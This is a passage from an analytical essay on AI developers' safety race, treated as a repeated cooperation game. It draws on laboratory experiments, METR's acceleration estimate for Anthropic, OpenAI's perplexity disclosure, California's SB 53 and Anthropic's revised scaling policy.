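Players were also less patient when there was less to gain. With a benefit of only 3 units, where always defecting is the sole equilibrium, they cooperated in just 32% of rounds and were far less willing to let a first defection pass. The broad result seems solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Camerer and co-authors in 2016, which succeeded.

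The players' patience doesn't seem to come from kindness. At the end of each session they could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to excuse a first defection. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping companies will behave the same way, since companies can be patient for the sake of profit.

However, players lost little by being patient in this game. A player who cooperated after a partner's defection lost 2 units, while mutual cooperation earned 6 a round. By the earlier arithmetic, a player in the AI race at the 60% cap who lets one Unsafe move pass loses about 47 of the 56 units it could have had, because it loses its share of the prize. Rival developers are likely to excuse each other's accidents only if a single release does not decide who wins.

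The experiment suggests that people can cope with some uncertainty about whether a rival meant to defect. Players knew when their own moves had gone wrong but couldn't tell their partners, so the experiment doesn't test the more useful possibility for transparency, that a company could explain its accident and be believed.

### Watching a rival through imperfect signals

An outside assessor can miss unsafe work, or report it where there was none. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied errors of this kind with 206 people at New York University. All of them played a game with the same average payoffs and a 90% chance of another round, but they saw different things. Some saw their partner's actual move. The others saw a signal that was right nine times in ten, either shared by both players or seen only by the player it informed.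 The cooperation rates come from the last four games of each session:

| What a player sees | People | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual move | 66 | 65% | 46% |
| Shared signals about both players' moves | 68 | 73% | 58% |
| A private signal about the partner's move | 72 | 61% | 46% |

Private signals ought to make cooperation very difficult. Suppose A is confident that B is cooperating, and then receives a signal that B has defected. A should conclude that the signal is probably wrong. B doesn't know that A received it, so if A retaliates, the retaliation will look unprovoked and B may strike back. A therefore does better to ignore the signal. But if A ignores every signal of defection, B can defect without being punished. Theorists have found strategies that solve this problem, but they require players to randomise their responses in a finely balanced way.

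The students cooperated about as often with private signals as with perfect information. Most seem to have used fairly simple rules. In both groups with imperfect signals, the common cooperative strategies let at least one bad signal pass, but none did in the group with perfect information. In the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that this change in strategy reduces how much noise lowers players' earnings.

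Cooperation over all rounds was statistically significantly higher with shared signals than with perfect information. But an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette found the opposite, so this result is not enough to conclude that a little noise is good for cooperation. The 12-point gap between shared and private signals is not significant, though with only four sessions of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage from sharing.

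If these results carry over to AI developers, monitoring may not have to be perfect. An assessor who is right nine times in ten might help sustain restraint, provided that companies don't retaliate at the first bad report. In the laboratory, however, signals arrived after every round and the players could not influence them. A developer can delay an inspection or conceal a project, so an assessor's errors would tend to favour developers with something to hide.

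Evidence from real companies is less reassuring about private information. Aoyagi and colleagues cite work by Harrington and Skrzypacz on firms that secretly agreed to restrain competition in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. These cartels went to great lengths to make each member's sales known to the others, evidently because they did not want to rely on private guesses. They also used sales between members to move profits from one firm to another. The agreements were bad for customers, but the problem of catching cheats was much the same.

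The number of rivals may also matter. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, also described by Aoyagi and colleagues, people in groups of 6 or 14 met a different member of the group in each round. They failed to sustain cooperation even where theory allowed it, while fixed pairs succeeded. Frontier developers face the same few rivals repeatedly and can watch all of them, so they are better placed to cooperate than players who keep changing partners. Cooperation is still harder for them than in a two-player game, because a company that sees one of several rivals racing cannot retaliate against that rival alone.

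### Talking before playing

A promise that can be broken without penalty does not change the payoffs. It may still change what each player expects the other to do, and p* shows how much those expectations can matter. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested free-form chat in an experiment with 234 people at two British universities. Most played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and knew that their partner was an AI. Each person played seven games with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, and an 80% chance of another round after each one.

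| Partner and chat | People | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round only | 72 | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 69% |

Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of their own moves without chat and in 84% with one conversation per game. Chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. The share of people whose play looked like constant defection fell from 40% to almost zero.

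Part of the difference could come from location, because the group without chat played in Birmingham and both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos consider the two sets of students comparable. The people who chatted with a human also played in Birmingham, and they cooperated much more than the group without chat, so location is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

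The AI's behaviour is probably a large part of why one conversation was enough. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten, followed the rules it announced and rarely defected first, so there was little for later conversations to repair. Anwar and Georgalos contrast this with Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, in which all the players were human. There, chat before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points, and chat before every round raised it further. Competing developers have more reason to bluff than this chatbot did, so they would probably need to keep talking.

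Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, which supports the idea that even an unenforced pledge can help. But the game's payoffs made cooperation relatively easy. They give a p* of about 27%, so a player needed only modest confidence in its partner for cooperation to be the better choice, and a conversation can provide that confidence. Conversation is not enough when a company expects one release to settle the race, because the company then does better by breaking its promise even if its rival is certain to keep its own.

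The experiment provides less evidence about commitments backed by a penalty, because players did not put down deposits that they would lose by breaking their word, and nobody outside the game enforced agreements.

### Punishing by defecting

In all of these experiments, a player could punish a partner only by defecting in turn. Whether that was worth doing depended heavily on the gains from cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated what each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies that their players appeared to use, with one move in eight reversed:

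| Strategy | Benefit of 8 units | Benefit of 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Punish once after two defections in a row | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Punish once after each defection (tit-for-tat) | 29.0 | 2.4 |
| Punish twice after each defection | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Never cooperate again after one defection | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Always defect | 21.0 | 3.7 |

The harsher strategies earned less when cooperation was worth a lot, but the ranking reversed completely when it was worth little. Developers therefore have reason to respond mildly to a first breach if they see large shared gains from restraint, and to respond harshly, or not cooperate in the first place, if they see small ones.

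Mild responses can be exploited. In the group with a benefit of 8 units, a player who defected in the first round and then punished only after two defections in a row would have earned slightly more than players using any of the observed strategies, though nobody appears to have tried this. A company with analysts looking for such strategies might be more likely to use one, especially where the first unsafe move can win a large prize.

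Harsh punishment can end cooperation by mistake when signals are unreliable. Suppose two players in the shared-signal game at New York University intend to cooperate, but will both defect forever after one bad signal about either of them. If each signal is wrong one time in ten, there is a 19% chance each round that an error ends their cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that such a pair can expect only 37% of what lasting cooperation would add to their payoffs.

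Some players kept defecting even when they clearly would have earned more by cooperating. When the benefit was 8 units and one move in eight was reversed, 16% of the Harvard participants defected in more than 85% of their rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these people never tried cooperating for long enough to learn this. In the same way, a developer convinced that everyone else will race could stay convinced, because its rivals respond to its racing by racing too.

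Participants in the chat experiment carried out their threats to punish in only about half of the cases where the partner defected. The AI rarely defected first, so there were probably few such cases. With that game's payoffs, retaliating half the time is still enough to deter defection, because a single defection gains 7 points and a 50% chance of one round's punishment loses the defector 12 on average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it would not be enough, because a rival would have to retaliate against at least two in three unsafe moves.

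A defection in the laboratory harms only the two players, but a developer that punishes a rival by cutting its own safety work also increases the risk to the public. Liability and forfeited deposits would penalise the company that cut safety first without requiring its rivals to cut theirs. These experiments cannot show how well such penalties would work, because defectors never had to pay a fine or damages.

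## Transparency: publishing how fast a developer is moving

In the laboratory games, the experimenters decided what each player could see, but AI developers choose what to reveal, and they usually keep the progress of their unreleased models secret. In November 2026, however, Anthropic let an outside group publish an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and OpenAI published internal measurements going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Each company had to weigh the public's interest in knowing against what rivals might do with the information.

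### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

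METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

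The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, so the estimate could be too low.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its rough guess that about 80% of it came from using AI in Anthropic's own research. If the current pace is twice the old one, that guess implies Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI.

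Other measures would have given a very different impression. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The Decoder reports another Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in what each engineer ships. A company that chose its own measure could therefore publish a speedup of 12, 8 or 2, depending on whether it wanted to impress investors or calm its rivals.

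Outsiders also could not see much of the acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model, had given the speed-up as 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. A rival that judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it, and this kind of hidden lead makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

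Anthropic's own reporting had been more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR published a review of part of that report on the same day as its study, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". The two estimates do not flatly contradict each other, because Anthropic's compares its pace with research without AI, while the study's compares it with Anthropic's earlier pace. Even so, METR, an outside organisation with access to the data, gave the public a more worrying picture than Anthropic had.

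### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and tell readers which ones relied on redacted evidence.

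Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal, as it acknowledges in the German text reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed about some of it, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell which side had the better case.

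Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprints. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

His reason is plausible, because a rival that learned where AI had sped up research most could copy the method and save months of trial and error. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Without the missing pages, outsiders cannot judge how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

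Redaction also deals with only part of the danger. It can withhold technical details that would help a rival go faster, but news of a competitor's speed can still motivate the rival to try. Anthropic removed the details but still published that it had doubled its pace, mostly by using its own AI, and that METR had seen no strong evidence of an obstacle in the next 12 months. A rival chief executive could decide from that alone to put more AI into research.

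### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's disclosure gave numbers but almost no detail about how the company achieved them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November.

The first stage in building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. A model choosing between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take text that the model did not see in training, note the probability p it gave to each token that came next, and average −log p. Lower values mean better predictions.

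| Model or range | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model within that group | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities of an unknown kind |

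If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. The models became far more capable over this small drop, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Rivals would then need each other's figures to check that everyone was keeping to the limits. He admits that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more.

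Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure of how fast a developer is moving, and Pachocki lists several of them. Developers test on different text, nobody knows the lowest possible value, and the measure doesn't capture anything a model gains after pretraining. The last weakness matters a great deal. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's values barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time the company had taught its models to reason through problems at length, but a rival watching only perplexity would have thought it was making no progress. He also reports doubts about whether the comparison is distorted by changes in how the models split text into tokens.

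OpenAI's values then improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, whereas METR thinks AI explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. The companies may differ, but the two accounts are hard to compare because Pachocki describes pretraining alone and METR describes models after all their training.

The figures come from OpenAI's own code, which rivals cannot normally use as a test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually guard such numbers as trade secrets and that other laboratories' values are not available. Microsoft may have followed OpenAI's example. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, replied that his company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same dataset.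 If so, companies can reciprocate openness as well as unsafe behaviour. However, Microsoft is a long-standing investor in OpenAI, so its reply is weak evidence of what Anthropic or Google would do. The Vanguard USA found no sign in OpenAI's post, or in early coverage of it, that any other developer had agreed to the proposed limits.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes the best-known argument against openness. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winning AI avoids disaster is the winner's s.

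A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The key assumption is that the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and both know that A's capability is 0.2 higher than B's. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could choose 0.29, win narrowly and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. To prevent this, A must lower its own safety level to 0.2, so that B could only draw level by taking no care at all. A then wins with an 80% chance of disaster. If A's known lead were 0.8, it could choose a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster would be 20%, so a lead that both teams know about is more dangerous when it is narrow.

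Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, the winner's safety level in these cases is μ/(2e), c/(1+e) and Δ/e, where c is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead, and none of the levels can exceed 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster, which are arithmetic on the published model:

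| Setting | Know neither capability | Know only their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities from 0 to 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Capabilities from 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capabilities from 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

(The last figure assumes that the leader takes as much care as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake.)

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. In these cases, though, the largest increase comes when teams learn their own capability, and real developers already know theirs. The last two columns are therefore the relevant comparison for a decision about disclosure. Openness makes no difference to the danger in the first setting, increases it in the second and reduces it in the third, where losing is less bad and a team that can see it is well ahead can be careful and still expect to win.

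Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the smallest lead always wins. Their key variable is how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. Revealing capabilities can show rivals that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less hard, or that they are close, which leads them to cut safety to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive.

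A small example, with illustrative numbers, shows how both effects can arise. Suppose B can go 20% faster by cutting safety, and that a company with speed x beats one with speed y with probability x^d/(x^d + y^d), where d sets how decisive the race is. A does not react. The table shows how much B's chance of winning rises if it cuts safety:

| | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A is exactly as fast as B | 4.5 points | 36 points |
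| A is twice as fast as B | 4.2 points | 0.5 points |

In the decisive race, if B thinks A is equally likely to be level or far ahead, it expects to gain about 18 points from cutting safety. If B would accept the added danger only for a gain of at least 25 points, it stays safe when it doesn't know A's position but cuts safety if it learns that A is level, so the information raises the risk. If B would accept the danger for a gain of 10 points, it cuts safety when it doesn't know A's position but stays safe if it learns that A is far ahead, so the information lowers the risk. When d is 1, B stays safe in every case, so the information has no effect.

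Nobody knows how decisive winning the real AI race would be. Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies most strongly to a company that expects the first very capable system to decide the outcome. A company has less to fear from letting rivals see its position if it expects many profitable releases, with customers spread among several suppliers.

### Safety practice, capability and speed

Both theories are about disclosing capability. A developer can also disclose its safety practices or how fast it is improving, and a rival is likely to react differently to each.

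Information about safety practice is the most likely to reassure rivals. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its main internal platform, and that a monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A laggard can learn very little from these figures about how far behind it is. Credible figures like these can give rivals the assurance they lack in a coordination game, but in a true dilemma, a rival could also use them to work out how much time it would gain by doing less. Anthropic also estimated that safety work received about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, which a sceptical competitor might think too low to be reassuring.

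When developers publish their capabilities, a laggard can see where it stands. For example, comparing Microsoft's reported 0.819 with OpenAI's 0.76 gives a measure of the gap between them, though only in pretraining. Whether this information calms or provokes the laggard depends on the size of the gap and on how decisive the race is. If rivals have overestimated a developer's capability, publishing it can reassure them, but the developer may prefer to let them keep believing that it is ahead.

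News about a rival's speed can be the most alarming kind, because it can mean that the gap will grow. Suppose company B is six months behind company A and both are moving at B's pace. If A doubles its speed, then a year later B is 18 months behind, measured at its own pace. B may decide that it must cut safety now, while it can still catch up, and METR's finding could lead a lagging company to the same conclusion.

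Companies that agreed to slow down would also have to publish their speed. A falling rate of improvement, confirmed by someone outside the company, is evidence that a developer is keeping its word, and gives rivals who see it less reason to race. Publishing speed is therefore most useful when it helps to verify an agreement. In November 2026 the leading developers had called for pacing but had set no common limit, so rivals could see that others were moving fast but had no assurance that they would slow down.

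The 2026 race experiment cannot show which reaction is stronger, because every participant saw the rival's moves, earnings, progress and risk after each round. Testing the effect of transparency would require hiding some of this information. Hiding only the moves would not be enough, because each kind of move always adds the same distance, so participants could work out a rival's move from its progress. The experimenter would need to make each company's progress depend partly on chance, and could then show one group the rival's moves, another the rival's position and a third neither.

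Hiding players' moves could make Unsafe play more or less common. A single Unsafe move brings a good payoff if the rival never responds but loses a little at the 60% cap if the rival copies it, so players whose moves are hidden would have less reason to stay Safe. But they would also see fewer Unsafe moves to respond to, and responding to such moves was the clearest pattern in participants' behaviour.

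### What California makes developers disclose

California requires some of this by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert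 the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Most of this concerns safety practice, with some information about capability. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish how fast it is improving, so it would not have required either of the November disclosures. It does require large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, including before release, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. An official can therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model without a rival learning that it is behind. Developers could report figures on speed in the same way, but this would not reassure rivals unless the state published some conclusion of its own.

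Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, except that a state can use legal powers to follow up later.

There is little evidence on compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was about how to read an ambiguous passage in the framework. SB 53 requires companies to follow what they have written, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin, so bad publicity would probably hurt a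 large developer more than the fine.

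## Commitment: Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

SB 53 enforces safety frameworks that developers write themselves and can rewrite. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, citing what its rivals might do if it stopped.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made this pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US rules for handling dangerous germs, and each higher level required stricter protection against theft and misuse. Models of the time, such as Claude 2, were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. If Anthropic could build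 such a model before it could meet level 3's safety requirements, it would pause training, delay release, or both.

Anthropic would judge a model's danger by how much it added to what people could already do, for example with search engines. A footnote excluded other companies' models from that baseline, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic therefore could not use a rival's dangerous model to justify building its own.

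In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It hoped other developers would adopt the same standard and then compete to solve safety problems, since they could keep scaling only by solving them.

The pledge included no penalty if Anthropic broke it, so the company risked only its reputation. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, as long as Anthropic published the new text before it took effect.

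Anthropic took the details of its policy fairly seriously. In a review of the first year, included in the policy log on its website, Anthropic (2026) admitted several small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the next version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three.

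### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An appendix contains the remaining promises about competitors:

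| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
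| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation in which reciprocal unsafe behaviour is most likely. The two promises to delay apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about all its competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often lack this evidence. A single secretive developer could be enough to cancel the second promise.

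The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

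Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the pledge. The April changes made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the table doesn't cover. Rivals cannot rely on this statement of intent as they could on a duty.

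The amendments also changed the definition of a highly capable model, and so the point at which the promises to delay begin. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely. METR's November estimate comes close to this line. However, METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier pace, while the policy uses the fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI. (The section on coordinated slowdown among companies covers Anthropic's delay of November 2026.)

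### The company's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a company statement in which Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it withdrew the pledge.

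*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have got a different impression.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Much earlier, in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and long-term benefit*, one commenter had predicted that Anthropic would probably not pause in the way its staff suggested, and thought such caution would be unwise given how other companies behaved.

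If Anthropic warned from the start that competition could undo its pledge, it has a reasonable answer to the charge of dishonesty. But those warnings would also have made the pledge less useful for stopping a race, because rivals who knew of them would have had little reason to slow down in return.

### Clauses that allow a company to follow its rivals

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security fell short. But it explicitly warned in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

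The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy, contained a similar clause. It allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards also had to remain stronger than the rival's. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules in 2026, so the clause may no longer apply.

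Both clauses allowed a company to answer a rival's unsafe behaviour with its own, much as a tit-for-tat player would. OpenAI's was more careful because it required confirmation, which makes a misunderstanding less likely to start a cycle of unsafe moves, and it limited how far the company could go. Anthropic's could apply when a rival was only about to cross the line, so a mistaken forecast might have triggered it. Anthropic's footnote also included no commitment to restore the safeguards if the rival improved, as a tit-for-tat player would.

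The argument that one company adds little to the risk is also dangerous when several companies use it. Suppose each of five developers would add a 2% chance of catastrophe by lowering its safeguards. Once one has done so, each of the others can say that its own 2% adds little. If all five lower their safeguards, the combined chance is almost 10%.

Defenders of such clauses argue that an unconditional promise would hand the lead to the least careful company. In the 2026 race experiment, staying Safe against a rival who always races earns less than a tenth of what mutual restraint does, which shows why this worries companies. If the winner's safeguards determine how dangerous the technology is, the public could also be worse off when the careful company drops out. But this defence assumes that the rival will not slow down in response, and that the careful company will stay more careful while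 it races. The second assumption becomes less convincing each time the company lowers its safeguards to keep up.

### A safety agreement with penalties

A company could avoid that choice by promising to stay safe only with rivals that make the same promise, and by accepting a penalty for breaking it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) modelled such an agreement between two companies in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Their race is a forerunner of the 2026 experiment and has the same round payoffs and the same speeds (1 for a safe company and 1.5 for an unsafe one). However, the first company to complete about 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000. The risk is the probability that a winner that has been unsafe throughout loses everything.

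At these speeds, the published formulas give three ranges of risk:

| Risk | Better for the two companies together | Behaviour that spreads without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Before the race, each company decides whether to join an agreement to stay safe. The agreement takes effect only if both join. A member that is then unsafe loses speed, either because its rival punishes it, at some cost to the rival's own speed, or because an outside institution does. A company that refuses to join can be unsafe without any penalty. Han and colleagues let five strategies compete:

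| Joins? | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Stays safe under an agreement and punishes cheats, but is unsafe if there is no agreement |
| Yes | The same, but leaves the punishing to others |
| Yes | Cheats by being unsafe anyway |
| No | Is openly unsafe |
| No | Is always safe |

With the risk set at 60%, we calculate from the published model that two companies that keep an agreement each earn about 51 per round on average, ignoring any cost of joining. A company that behaves unsafely against a rival that is always safe earns about 61, so racing is tempting. But members behave safely only towards other members. If a company refuses to join and races, its rival races too, and both earn about 31. This threat gives companies a reason to sign.

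Cheating after signing is also unattractive if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 1 cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the rival by 0.3, the rival still moves at 0.7 and wins. If it slows the rival by 1, the rival stops and the cheat can still win. This probably explains why Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient.

They compare the agreement with a blanket penalty on all unsafe work. At high risk, both lead to safe behaviour. In the middle range, much unsafe behaviour remains under blanket penalties that place a heavy burden on the punisher, and the agreement reduces it because refusing to sign no longer brings an advantage. At low risk, a strong blanket penalty that places little burden on the punisher discourages racing even though both companies would gain from it, while the agreement lets them openly refuse to sign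 and race. A regulator who doesn't know the true risk might therefore prefer a voluntary agreement.

The low-risk result depends on counting only the companies' payoffs, so the model treats racing as beneficial even when an unsafe winner has a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster would also harm the public, blanket penalties could be better in the cases where the model favours leaving companies free to refuse. The model also assumes that a safe company can see when its partner cheats, and it covers only agreements between two companies.

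Anthropic's current policy includes the model's conditional restraint but not its penalty. The company promises to match competitors that have strong protections, but it forfeits nothing if it breaks that promise.

### The number of firms and the effect of one firm's promise

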